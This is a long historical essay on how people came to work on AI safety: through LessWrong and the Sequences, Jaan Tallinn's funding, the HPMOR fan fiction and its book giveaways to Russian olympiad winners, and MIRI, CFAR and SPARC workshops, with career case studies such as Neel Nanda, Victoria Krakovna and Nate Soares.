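In his LessWrong post *So You Want to Save the World*, Muehlhauser wrote that mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers would have to do the work, and that most people could help best by donating to an organisation working on the problem. This was reasonable advice from a tiny institute short of money, but a reader who followed it could donate within five minutes and then had no reason to keep commenting.

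Julia Wise, an effective altruist committed to global health, read a great deal of LessWrong in the summer of 2011. In *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization* (2022), she recalled that the only concrete thing to do seemed to be to give money to MIRI, and she didn't like the idea of spending resources that way.

Others spent years around these communities before working on AI safety. The LessWrong user Prometheus had been close to rationalist and transhumanist circles for their entire adult life before starting work in the field, about two months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In *Prometheus's Shortform*, they describe finally feeling content to be working on something important and neglected, then hearing their own mother talk about AI about eight weeks later. Prometheus could easily imagine having joined in about 2012.

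Worley's gap was longer, and he explained it differently, saying that he and the others on SL4 didn't yet know how to think well enough to help. Perhaps both explanations are partly right. Either way, a reader could be a regular for ten years, agree with the argument and do nothing. Hardly any of the readers who drifted away for good, as Soares nearly did, left accounts.

### Funders, founders and the companies building AI

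Donating was plainly the right advice for one reader, Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who became rich as part of the team that built Skype. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, he told his interviewer, Nathan Labenz, that he had been persuaded by the idea of a machine improving itself, which he had read about on Overcoming Bias when Yudkowsky was writing there. He then checked the argument as he would check a program, looking for a step that relied on a metaphor or left something unspecified, and couldn't find one.

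GiveWell (2011) recorded a May 2011 conversation in which Tallinn told Karnofsky that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He said he knew little about its research, and thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. By 2018 he was crediting the blog, but the two accounts are consistent, since Yudkowsky wrote there while working for the institute.

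Tallinn entered the field by giving money, so he never needed anyone to judge his posts or offer him a job. By 2018 he had contributed to between ten and twenty organisations and projects. He usually gave seed money to people he thought capable and well-intentioned, then more if they stuck with it and got results. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. *Jaan Tallinn*, a 2025 SCAI profile for a Singapore conference on AI, also lists him as a board member of the Center for AI Safety. He easily counts as a lasting contributor, but funding and doing research are such different outcomes that it makes little sense to add them up. As a rich reader of Overcoming Bias, he may have paid for more AI safety research than all the volunteers who posted there could have done, but nobody could plan on finding another reader like him.

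Tallinn tried to recruit wealthy people, though an adviser had warned him that he wouldn't get anywhere. In *Jaan Tallinn*, an interview on the Manifold podcast, he said the adviser was right. He had talked to "about a thousand billionaires or so", surely a loose figure, and had very little to show for it. Elon Musk and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose money Open Philanthropy gives away, became interested without his help.

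Tallinn had more luck with the philosopher Huw Price, who had heard the arguments about AI many times without taking them very seriously. Then the two shared a taxi in Copenhagen. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price described the ride in CSER's *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, and he went on to co-found the Cambridge centre with Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees. By Tallinn's account, Price was persuaded because the person making the argument had a reputation as a practical man in software. So an argument from a blog changed Price's mind, apparently without his needing to read the blog. Surveys that ask people where they first heard of AI risk would miss this kind of influence.

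The same channel also brought money into AI development. Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* records that Tallinn invested early in DeepMind, the London company that Google later bought, and in Anthropic, which now makes some of the most capable models in the world. He also served as an investor director of DeepMind. An investor who fears AI can hope to make its builders more careful from the inside, but he is still funding their work.

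This was consistent with the original message, since the Singularity Institute had itself set out to build a self-improving AI. Anyone who accepts that machines could soon become far more intelligent than people will see that AI might be the most powerful technology ever made. If they also doubt that it will be dangerous, or think it would be safer in their own hands than in someone else's, they have a strong reason to start a company.

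It is much harder to establish how many of the people building AI got the idea from these lists and blogs. An online summary of the podcast series *The Last Invention* describes Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, as an early member of the extropian community, but without a date or his own account, it doesn't show whether the lists influenced him. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, publicly credited Yudkowsky with getting people interested in AGI. Altman was in a good position to know, although he named no one and was talking about a critic of his own company. His remark is decent evidence that Yudkowsky's writing reached the people who were building AI, but poor evidence of how any one of them came to the field.

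## Fan fiction: Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality

Unlike SL4 and Overcoming Bias, HPMOR could attract readers simply because they liked Harry Potter. The story contains almost nothing about AI, but the head of a research team at Google DeepMind traces his interest in AI safety back to it.

The New Statesman (2025) puts the story's length at 661,619 words in 122 chapters, which takes about 44 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Few people would listen to a stranger explain for that long why machines might kill everyone, but many will spend that long reading a good story.

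### What readers learn from Harry

On the train to Hogwarts, Harry plays a game with Hermione, in a scene that readers have quoted from on Bookmate, an e-book service. Harry has a secret rule about groups of three numbers, and 2-4-6 fits it. Hermione can suggest other groups, and he will tell her whether each one fits, before she guesses the rule. A typical player suspects that the numbers must go up by two, so she tries 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24. Both fit, so she announces her rule, but she is wrong because any three numbers in ascending order fit. Trying 1-2-3, which her rule excludes, would have shown her the mistake.

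Harry calls this "positive bias", meaning that people look for cases where their theory predicts a yes and forget to try the ones where it predicts a no. He adds that only 20% of adults get the answer right, which is about what the psychologist Peter Wason found when he ran the experiment in 1960. Elsewhere in Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Harry describes students who named the times by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish their homework. Only 13%, 19% and 45% finished by those times, so more than half missed even the deadline they were 99% sure of meeting.

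Yudkowsky had already written about both experiments on Overcoming Bias in 2007, in essays that became part of the Sequences. Readers who enjoyed being caught out by the train scene could find many similar lessons there. The story also gave them a reason to want those lessons, because Yudkowsky's Harry often wins by knowing something the reader could learn too. Reasoning well therefore looks like a power that an ordinary teenager might acquire.

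Harry also tells Hermione that a hero can't get rid of a problem by reporting it to a teacher, because if the teacher fails, the result is still the hero's fault. He calls this "heroic responsibility". A teenager who takes this to heart will find it harder to assume that governments or scientists will deal with the danger from AI.

HPMOR refers to AI safety mostly by allusion. In J. K. Rowling's original, the inscription on a magic mirror, read backwards, says the mirror shows a person's "heart's desire". HPMOR changes this to "coherent extrapolated volition". Yudkowsky had introduced that phrase in 2004 for the goal he thought a Friendly AI should have, which was roughly to do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Readers can follow the plot without knowing the phrase, but those who look it up find a proposal about AI.

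Yudkowsky published HPMOR under the pen name "Less Wrong", and his author's notes pointed readers to the LessWrong website and his other projects. The first chapter appeared about ten months after he had lifted the ban on discussing AI on LessWrong, so readers who followed the links found the argument about AI among the essays on reasoning. Many of the site's newcomers from 2010 onwards came this way. Not everyone stayed, and Soares followed the links in 2010 but left after looking around.

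### Two readers aged fourteen

Sonia Joseph first read HPMOR at fourteen and read it four times in her teens. "I loved it," she told Huet (2023) in *Silicon Valley's OBSESSION with the AI APOCALYPSE* (Bloomberg Businessweek). Four readings come to more than two and a half million words, which is good evidence of how strongly the story could hold a teenager. But her reading counts as first exposure only if the story led her to the argument about AI.

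*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* introduced Neel Nanda to AI safety. He runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to reverse engineer how trained neural networks produce their answers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, he said that around 2013, when he was about fourteen, he came across "this really good Harry Potter fan fiction". Through it he learned about effective altruism and read about AI safety. He thought the people involved seemed reasonable and accepted their arguments, but did "absolutely nothing" about them for years.

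Nanda studied pure mathematics at Cambridge and spent his summers as an intern at trading firms, which he liked. He knew AI safety research mostly through highly mathematical work such as MIRI's logical induction. He couldn't see the use of it, and says he still can't. Then he had a careers call with 80,000 Hours, which annoyed him because the adviser kept telling him to work on AI safety. But the adviser also put him in touch with researchers, and he found that they were sane people with respectable jobs whose work made sense to him. They told him that GPT-3 had made useful new experiments possible.

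Nanda graduated in 2020 with an offer from Jane Street, a trading firm. The pandemic had made his plan to do a master's degree less attractive, and he realised that he could try AI safety for a year and leave if he hated it. He did three internships, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, at DeepMind and at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He didn't much enjoy any of them, but he writes in *About Me* that after that year he decided the risk from powerful AI was worth spending his career on. Chris Olah then hired him as roughly the fourth member of Anthropic's interpretability team, and he fell in love with the work. He later moved to DeepMind as an individual researcher and took over the team there a few months later, when its lead stepped down.

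Nanda's first exposure came around 2013. He began working in the field in 2020 and became convinced about a year later, having taken the internships partly to help him decide. He has done AI safety work for more than five years and counts as a lasting contributor.

HPMOR probably influenced Nanda's career by making the careers call more likely, though seven years passed before he acted. He had heard of effective altruism because of the story, and a mathematics student with a job offer in finance would be unlikely to ask 80,000 Hours for advice without having heard of it. But he might have heard of it at Cambridge anyway. From the call onward, his plans changed because of the people he met and the state of the technology, neither of which had much to do with the story.

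Nanda also leaves LessWrong out of his account, going straight from the story to effective altruism. This may be how it happened, or he may have skipped a stage that didn't matter to his listeners, as Soares did in 2014. He did join the rationalists at some point, since he considers himself part of their community as well as effective altruism, and he has written lesson plans based on CFAR's classes.

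Joseph and Nanda were both much younger than Soares and Muehlhauser were when they took up the Sequences. A fourteen-year-old reader can still choose what to study but can't do much about AI for several years, and in that time may forget about it or, as nearly happened with Nanda, find something else they like.

### Printed copies for olympiad winners

Some supporters wanted to give the book directly to talented teenagers. In 2019 Mikhail Yagudin asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $28,000 to print copies for contestants at the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv that year and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in Saint Petersburg in 2020. The organisers had agreed to hand them out as prizes. With about 650 recipients, each set of four hardbacks would cost at most $43.

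One of the fund's managers, Oliver Habryka, recommended the grant in *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019). He argued that olympiads select strongly for intelligence, and that the contestants had not yet made commitments such as choosing a university, so a book that taught them to think better could have a large effect. He had been to SPARC events and liked the pupils' altruism and ambition. He was least sure about Yagudin's team, whom he didn't know, but it reassured him that they were coordinating with SPARC, which gave similar books to similar pupils, and with the group that had printed HPMOR in Russian.

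The recommendation started a long argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. Critics said there was no evidence that this was among the best ways to spend $28,000 on the long-term future. Some supporters thought nobody should try to persuade olympiad contestants to join a movement, and preferred HPMOR because it was mostly a good read about how to think. People also disagreed about whether a teenager would open a set of about 2,000 pages. CFAR gave people a less daunting booklet of the first 17 chapters. But one supporter of the grant, who had lent a full printed set to at least five people, guessed that perhaps one of them would have read the story if given only a link or a few opening chapters.

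The fund never paid the grant. The final version of the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report lists it among the grants that the managers recommended but the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose approval was required, rejected. The total fell by $48,000, from $923,150 to $875,150, which matches this $28,000 grant plus another rejected grant of $20,000. Some people still remember the grant as having been paid. In January 2025 a critic on the forum attacked a different book scheme as the wasteful result of "the 28 thousand dollar grant". The man who ran that scheme denied any connection, but he also wrote as if the money had been paid.

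Mikhail Samin's project was much larger than Yagudin's. He and his collaborators crowdfunded 11 million rubles to print HPMOR in Russian, a Russian crowdfunding record according to their announcement, reposted in English as prog.world's *We give the book “Harry Potter and the Methods of Rational Thinking”*. They printed 21,000 three-volume sets, sent about 11,000 to backers and promised others to winners of school and student olympiads. Samin also said that Habryka had been wrong about the coordination, because the group that printed the Russian edition was his and had nothing to do with Yagudin's plan. One of Habryka's two reasons for trusting Yagudin's team was therefore mistaken.

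The olympiad mailings began in December 2022. In *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, Samin wrote that he hoped able students would read the book, pass it to their friends and pick up some of its values. Emails would then introduce them to 80,000 Hours and effective altruism, and some would go on to work on particular problems. He had planned to have 80,000 Hours' material translated and printed first, so that students would get both together. But Russia had just banned many mentions of LGBTQ people in books, and he wasn't sure that HPMOR would stay legal, so he hurried.

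Within weeks he had sent 400 sets, and about 250 of those students had also asked for *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book about keeping AI under human control. By January 2025, 1,500 olympiad winners had a set, including more than 60 medallists from the IMO and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Another 2,126 sets had gone to libraries. The crowdfunding money had run out, and the organisers had spent about 2.2 million rubles of their own.

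According to Samin (2025), in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, the organisers had contact details for all 1,500 medallists but had used them only once, to tell those still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers. A couple of them became fellows. Neither Samin nor anyone else he knew in the Russian-speaking effective altruism community had time to do more. He was looking for someone who could write to the medallists about AI risk and offer them a call.

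In the LessWrong replies to *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, one commenter said this sounded like a "cult tactic". Samin replied that capable people should learn about what is probably humanity's most important problem and be able to work on it if they decided they wanted to. The students had asked for the books, and nothing suggests that he pressured anyone. The commenter still had a point, since a student who fills in a form for a free novel may not expect that the sender hopes they will change careers.

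In 2026 the organisers published some feedback in *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR*. More than half of those who rated the books gave them ten out of ten. They were a favourable sample, because only students who wanted a very long Harry Potter story had asked for the books, and some had already read it online. The ratings also measure only how much readers liked the books. The organisers still had 5,500 sets to give away and were asking for ideas about what to do with the readers.

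### Whether the story is enough

Samin makes the strongest claim for the book, writing in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *I'm confused about this discrepancy between LessWrong and EA Forum* that "approximately everyone" of Russian origin working on AI safety got into it because of HPMOR. He called the evidence anecdotal and gave the example of an IOI gold medallist who had contacted him a few days earlier while working through ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers. In the same discussion, an IMO medallist said that reading HPMOR ten years before was part of the reason they had gone into AI safety. Another IMO medallist saw no value in giving the story to potential researchers and doubted that olympiad winners were a useful audience.

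Even if Samin is right that nearly all these researchers have read HPMOR, that is striking only if they are much more likely to have read it than classmates who went to work for banks and search engines. If 80% of Russian students who are good enough at mathematics and programming to do AI research have read it, then about 80% of those who go into AI safety will have read it too, even if it has never changed anybody's mind. Samin believes that the story is very well known in these circles, and that Russian children who like mathematics often like this kind of book. If so, "approximately everyone" is weaker evidence than it looks. He did say *because of*, so he presumably heard some of these researchers credit the book. Their accounts would be better evidence than the count and are worth writing down.

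Samin's descriptions suggest that the story rarely brings people in by itself. In his earlier post, he wrote that most Russian effective altruists had got involved after reading HPMOR "and then the LW sequences". In the forum discussion, he agreed that most of the book's impact comes from a "fun attraction to adjacent ideas" rather than from what it communicates directly. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner thinks it is the best way to make someone want to read the Sequences. On this view, HPMOR gets people interested in the essays, and the essays persuade them. Soares's path fits this well. Nanda's fits only partly, because he seems to have turned to effective altruism next, but he too found the argument about AI outside the story.

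Samin claims that the story itself makes mathematical people do more to try to save the world. This is plausible, given how much Harry talks about responsibility, but neither Nanda nor Soares is an example of it. Nanda read the story, accepted the arguments about AI and then did internships in finance. Soares had wanted to save the world since he was fourteen, several years before Yudkowsky wrote the first chapter.

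The Spectator's *The end is nigh* names Caroline Ellison among the people HPMOR inspired. Like Nanda, she worked at Jane Street. She later ran Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and pleaded guilty to fraud in 2022. The story didn't make her commit fraud, but anyone who credits it with leading some readers into research should also account for the readers who took other paths. Most of them enjoyed the story and carried on with their lives.

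The readers who went on to AI safety were likely already disposed to it. They were good at mathematics or programming, they liked seeing a clever person find the flaw in what everyone believed, and many were drawn to big problems. Roughly the same traits lead someone to finish HPMOR, and Habryka and Samin aimed at olympiad winners because so many of them have these traits. The story could introduce such readers to a particular author and a particular group of people years before they would otherwise have come across them. That may matter a lot to a fourteen-year-old, but its effect is very hard to separate from what the reader would have done anyway.

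The Russian mailing list offers the best chance of finding out whether the story brings readers into AI safety. An email could ask the 1,500 recipients what they are doing now, whether they had read the story before the parcel arrived and what they read next. Olympiad winners who never asked for a set could serve as a comparison group, though an imperfect one, since the students who asked were already keener. The answers would come too early to settle much, because if the recipients take as long as Nanda did, the first of them will reach AI safety in about 2029.

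## Meetups, fellowships and workshops

Samin's 1,500 olympiad winners got a very long book but had nobody to discuss it with. Most of what people heard at meetups, fellowships and workshops was already online, but there they could raise objections with someone who could answer them and who, in a few cases, had a job to offer.

Hardly anyone seems to have first heard of AI risk at one of these events. In 2017 CFAR interviewed 22 of the past participants whose work it rated most highly. Twelve of them worked directly on AI safety. All twelve had known about the subject before they came, and it was already a major focus for eight of them (CFAR, 2017).

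### Local meetups

LessWrong meetups were open to anyone, and AI was only one of the subjects. Victoria Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard and a regular at the Boston meetups, announced one about polyphasic sleep (sleeping in several short stretches) and another about expanding one's comfort zone. A few groups were more technical. The *MIRIxUW workshop report* describes a session where four people went through three papers on logic and probability, spending most of their time on one. Because open meetups have no admissions list, nobody can say what share of attendees went on to work on AI safety.

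A single conversation could be enough to bring someone into the field. A physics graduate student in Santa Barbara was already posting on LessWrong when Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute visited and proposed a meetup. The next day she talked with the student about existential risk. According to the student's account on xuenay's blog, Salamon argued that with billions of lives at stake, a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the outcome was like saving millions of people for certain. The student asked the physics department for a leave of absence, moved to Santa Clara to help with the institute's summer fellowship programme, and stayed on.

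Krakovna's own route took longer. Until 2011 she had mostly just read rationalist writing online. That summer she went to a week-long "minicamp", a forerunner of CFAR's workshops. In an origin story she later posted on LessWrong, she compared it to the Canadian mathematics camps she had loved at school, except that the people were adults and the problems were real. After the camp she kept in touch with the others through video calls for a year or so and tried to use the techniques, but slid back into her old habits.

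The minicamp had made her want more of that kind of company, though, so when she moved to Boston that autumn she started going to the meetups every few weeks. On a trip to New York she saw a house where rationalists lived together and met every day, and felt "ridiculously envious". She proposed a Boston version at a meetup, and in September 2013 she and several others moved into a seven-bedroom apartment in Somerville, which they called Citadel. They held weekly sessions on goals and habits, and gave one another small gems as rewards for things like trying a new dance.

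Jaan Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark visited Citadel that autumn. Krakovna met them through this visit, according to *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (CFAR, 2017). In March 2014 the three founded the Future of Life Institute with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers, some from the meetups, and Citadel was their base. Less than a year later the institute held the Puerto Rico conference for which MIRI had written its technical agenda. The conference led Elon Musk to give $10 million for AI safety research, and Krakovna met DeepMind's leaders there. By January 2017 she had finished her doctorate and joined DeepMind's safety team. The Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna* page lists her as a DeepMind research scientist and a member of the institute's board, and she counts as a lasting contributor.

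It is harder to say when she became convinced that AI safety mattered. In a profile, also titled *Victoria Krakovna*, she says that she got involved in the rationality community in graduate school and "became convinced of the importance of the long-term future and AI safety". CFAR gives a similar account and credits conversations with people in Boston. But the origin story she wrote soon after moving into Citadel doesn't mention AI. In a comment that probably dates from the same winter, she counted herself among those who cared about Friendly AI "much less than, say, building rationality skills". "Friendly AI" could have meant MIRI's approach in particular, so she may have worried about AI more than this suggests. Still, she seems to have joined the community for the company and the self-improvement, and to have taken up AI safety only shortly before, or even while, she helped to found an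 organisation for it.

Krakovna guesses that without the rationality community the institute probably would not have existed in the same form. The other founders would still have had money and contacts, and Tallinn, Tegmark and Aguirre had already worked together on a conference in 2011. But they lacked a group of enthusiastic people with free evenings, and the Boston meetups had been bringing such people together for years.

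### The Singularity Institute's fellows

In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong users lived and worked together in a big house in Santa Clara at the invitation of the Singularity Institute (SIAI). That December, Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009) invited more people to come on a rolling basis. Stays lasted from a week to three months, according to *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010). The institute covered food, lodging and flights, but at first it paid no stipend. Applicants emailed a CV and a few sentences to Salamon, who urged people not to be intimidated and to apply if in doubt.

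Many prospective fellows must have been intimidated. A software developer from Sweden, who gave up five weeks of vacation to take part in 2009, had worried about not being "anywhere near talented enough". In a comment on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, the developer said this hadn't been a problem. The work included the website for the Singularity Summit and The Uncertain Future, a project for assigning probabilities to what might happen with AI. Blog readers can easily believe that the writers are all cleverer than they are, and spending five weeks with them is a good way to correct that impression.

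Salamon wrote that working with this crowd had "transformed my world; it felt like I was learning to think". She was advertising the programme, but she was also describing her own experience at the time, so her remark is good evidence of how the group affected her. It doesn't show how she first came across the AI argument, and she must have become involved earlier, since she was already recruiting fellows in 2009. Katja Grace, who later helped start AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop, may have come through the same programme, but counting her as a documented case would require a dated account of her stay.

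The institute's staff told Karnofsky that by February 2011 the programme cost about $15,000 a month, and that some fellows received $1,500 a month on top of room and board. The programme's clearest success is Muehlhauser, who arrived as a fellow that year and was soon running the institute. Other successes are hard to count, because the institute never published a list of what all its fellows went on to do, and many came for a few weeks between other commitments.

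The programme also had a weakness that more careful admissions would not have fixed, which was that the institute had little technical work to give people. In his review of the institute's research, MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser wrote that most of its effort between 2006 and early 2013 went to outreach, and he thought that none of its earlier publications had described an open problem as precisely as the 2013 papers did. A gifted mathematician who came to Santa Clara could build a website or discuss the future of humanity, but this gave little evidence of whether they could do the research. In 2011 the institute instead tried a ten-week "Rationality Boot Camp", along with the minicamp that Krakovna attended. The minicamp went so well that its organisers set up CFAR.

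### Research workshops, from application to job

Suitable problems existed by then, and small groups were solving them together. In March 2010 the institute held a workshop on decision theory with Yudkowsky, Salamon, Wei Dai and others. Dai, who valued his privacy, came in person then and again in 2013. The workshop led to a mailing list, which Muehlhauser credited with much of the later progress in the area, mostly by people who never worked for the institute.

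The participants in the November 2012 workshop were Yudkowsky; Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley; and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI (2013) reported that they had found a way around several old paradoxes of self-reference. A sentence such as "this sentence is false" can't be true or false without contradiction, so a logical system can't consistently define truth for its own sentences. The group found that a system can come close to doing so if it assigns probabilities to the sentences instead.

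MIRI held five more workshops in 2013, and in June it opened an online application form. By the end of the year it had received 227 serious applications. It had dealt with 180 of them and judged 60 promising, and 23 of those people had attended a workshop. About half of the 23 were almost or entirely unknown to MIRI, so the form brought in people MIRI would not have thought to invite. MIRI also published a list of recommended textbooks. Nate Soares prepared for the December workshop, his trial run, by working through several of them.

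Thirteen people attended a MIRI workshop in Berkeley from 14 to 20 December. MIRI's *Research Workshops* page lists mathematicians from Harvard and Princeton, a philosopher from Munich, the physicist John Baez and Benya Fallenstein of Bristol University, who had already done research with MIRI. Like all that year's workshops, it began with a day or two of tutorials. The group then worked on what MIRI called the Löbian obstacle.

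Suppose an AI takes an action only when it can prove that the action is safe, using a formal system of logic $T$. It wants to build a better version of itself that reasons in the same way. To approve this successor, the AI needs to know that anything its successor proves will be true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that gets in the way:

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

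Here $T \vdash P$ means that $T$ proves the statement $P$, and $\Box P$ is the statement "$T$ proves $P$". So if $T$ can prove that $P$ is true if $T$ proves it, then $T$ can prove $P$. If $T$ could prove this conditional for every statement, it would prove every statement, including the false ones. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true. The AI can prove this about a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor can prove it only about a still weaker one, so the AI's descendants get worse at reasoning with each generation.

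On 31 December, eleven days after the workshop ended, MIRI announced *7 New Technical Reports and a New Paper* (2013). In one report, Fallenstein described an endless sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is free of contradictions. Yudkowsky wrote about the danger that an AI which trusts its successors too readily might put off a task forever, always sure that a later version will do it. Soares, who had been learning logic from textbooks for less than a year, wrote another of the reports.

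The workshop let MIRI see how someone thought over a whole week and whether they could write up a result afterwards. It also mattered for Soares that Fallenstein was there. She asked after him, and in CFAR's case studies he says this is why MIRI brought him on as a researcher in 2014. He expects that without her it would have taken him at least a couple more years to get involved. His accounts from 2013 and 2014 describe coming to the field through reading and don't mention her.

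Fallenstein was harder to hire. MIRI had talked about employing her full time, but the idea felt impossible to her for reasons she couldn't put into words. Shortly after a CFAR workshop in July 2013, she talked it over with a CFAR staff member and tried goal factoring, in which people list everything they get out of an activity and ask whether they could get each thing some other way. She worked out why leaving her doctoral programme felt so bad, decided the problems were fixable, and joined MIRI in March 2014. Neither MIRI nor CFAR had to persuade her that AI was dangerous. Soares later gave her much of the credit for MIRI's turn to technical research.

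Patrick LaVictoire, who had a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley, was undecided between staying in academia and becoming a data scientist when he attended a CFAR workshop in 2012. The workshop helped him choose industry and strengthened his ties with people around MIRI, who drew him into its research workshops. He and other participants wrote a paper that came out of one of them.

The paper deals with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The players are computer programs that can read each other's code. Suppose a program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program will cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. This follows from Löb's theorem, the same theorem that stopped an AI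 from trusting its successor. Let $P$ be "both cooperate". If there were a proof of $P$, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make $P$ true. The programs can prove this, so by the theorem they can prove $P$, and so they cooperate.

LaVictoire joined MIRI in March 2015, according to MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015). Looking back, he estimated that CFAR's existence had raised the chance of his working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%, though he didn't expect this estimate to be very accurate.

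The 2013 workshops drew 35 researchers. At least six of them later worked at MIRI or accepted a job there: Fallenstein, Soares, LaVictoire, Bárász, Abram Demski and Andrew Critch. That is a high rate for week-long workshops, but several of the six already knew MIRI's work well before attending.

The workshops did worse at reaching established academics. Only three of the 35 had a faculty post at assistant professor level or above, almost all were under thirty, and three were women. Muehlhauser had also hoped that participants would go home and do more research on their own. When he asked top researchers why they weren't more interested, perhaps their most common complaint was that MIRI's work wasn't formal enough, or wasn't clear enough to be worth the effort. One example he gave was a conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, later a professor at Berkeley. Steinhardt was evidently discussing the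 research with MIRI by then, but the conversation doesn't show what first interested him in it.

### The summer of 2015

After the Puerto Rico conference, MIRI expected a wave of interest in AI safety and knew it was short of researchers. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) describes two remedies. The first was a series of six introductory workshops, each spending three days on one topic from the technical agenda. Four MIRI researchers attended every workshop, and forty other people attended at least one. At least six of the forty later did AI safety research professionally: Krakovna, Demski, Vanessa Kosoy, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, and Jan Leike, who later co-led alignment research at OpenAI.

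The second was the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which CFAR ran and MIRI paid for. It was free and had no formal prerequisites, and applicants were admitted by interview. The organisers thought of it late and said they would go ahead only if they found at least fourteen good participants. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* gives the dates as 7 to 26 July. The programme taught CFAR's techniques alongside the technical research, so participants could spend a morning on a whiteboard problem and the afternoon on how to get unstuck.

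Scott Garrabrant went to both. As a mathematics student at the University of California, Los Angeles, he had already made progress on some of MIRI's problems. In early May he was one of nine people at the first introductory workshop, on decision theory. In July he joined the summer programme with a year of graduate school left, undecided between MIRI and a postdoctoral job in combinatorics. The people he met there got him excited about MIRI and encouraged him to "munchkin and graduate at a weird time" ("munchkin" is gamers' slang for exploiting the rules). MIRI announced in its *September 2015 Newsletter* that it was hiring him. He finished his doctorate in five months and joined MIRI's full-time research team in December, where he became the main person behind logical induction.

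Garrabrant guesses that without the programme he would most likely have joined half a year later, although he might have taken the postdoctoral job. So the programme probably gave MIRI an extra six months of his work, and possibly all of it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a logic student at Berkeley, attended the same three-week programme. He had assumed that he would need several more years of education before he could contribute to AI safety, but he learned there that he didn't have to wait for anyone's permission. He became a research associate at MIRI.

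MIRI and CFAR were still running the programme in 2019, its fifth year. By then it had shrunk to two weeks and had a sister programme, AI Risk for Computer Scientists. According to colm, who answered applicants' questions on LessWrong, the newer programme lasted five days, ran about every two months, and was for people who knew more about computing than mathematics.

In July 2018, MIRI listed Evan Hubinger, later an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, among its own participants at a weekend workshop for research interns from MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The listing is good evidence that he had begun working in the field by that summer, but it doesn't show how he got the internship, which may have mattered more than the workshop.

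### CFAR workshops and SPARC

CFAR's ordinary workshops were for a much wider public, and most people didn't come to them to learn about AI. An introductory workshop took about five days and taught goal factoring, double crux and other techniques. In double crux, two people who disagree look for a claim that would change both their minds if it turned out to be false. People could also use a version of this on themselves when they felt torn, and CFAR told its alumni that a "surprising amount" of its impact had come from helping people do this about existential risk. Someone may believe that AI could kill everyone and still feel no inclination to act, and reading more essays is unlikely to change that.

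Jessica Taylor, for example, was already part of the Bay Area rationality community and expected to go to Google when she attended a workshop in January 2015. She spent much of the workshop deciding between Google and MIRI, discussed the choice with participants and staff, and chose MIRI. She afterwards thought that without the workshop she would probably still have ended up at MIRI, but later, and put the chance that she never would have at between 10% and 50%.

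An informal conversation could have the same effect. In *Swimming Upstream*, a graduate student describes telling Salamon, during a conversation in a car, about his preparations for work on AI safety. She asked, "Why are you working on molecules, then?", and the question changed his career.

Andrew Critch came to AI safety as a teacher. He co-founded CFAR, earned a mathematics doctorate at Berkeley and worked for a time as a trader at Jane Street. MIRI's workshop list includes him at its April and July 2013 workshops. The April entry may be a mistake, because the list gives the same eight names for both workshops, while the 2013 review counted twelve people in April. Either way, he had been doing research with MIRI for two years when it hired him in 2015 as its fifth research fellow. Helping to run a programme evidently gave him the same contacts that participants got, and for much longer.

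SPARC reached even younger people. It takes secondary school pupils for two weeks, many of them with top scores in national or international mathematics competitions. Open Philanthropy recommended $304,000 for it over 2016 and 2017, largely because it thought well of several of the instructors. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality SPARC 2022* (2022) recommended another $700,000, in the belief that SPARC could encourage pupils to work on projects related to effective altruism and reducing global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy's *SPARC* (2024) announced a final "exit grant" of $180,000.

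None of these grant pages gives the number of former pupils who went into AI safety. In 2016 this was reasonable, because the first pupils had been at school only four years before. By 2024 they were in their late twenties and a count would have been possible, but it would have been hard to interpret, because AI companies compete to hire people this good at mathematics whether or not they attended a two-week summer camp.

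### CFAR's count of its own successes

CFAR made the most serious attempt to find out what its alumni went on to do. In 2016 and 2017 it sent them all a survey. Its staff then read each person's answers and judged whether the person's current path was likely to do a lot of good, whether it was much better than their old path, and whether CFAR had played a significant part in the change. They answered yes to all three for 159 of the 894 alumni CFAR had by June 2017, or about 18%.

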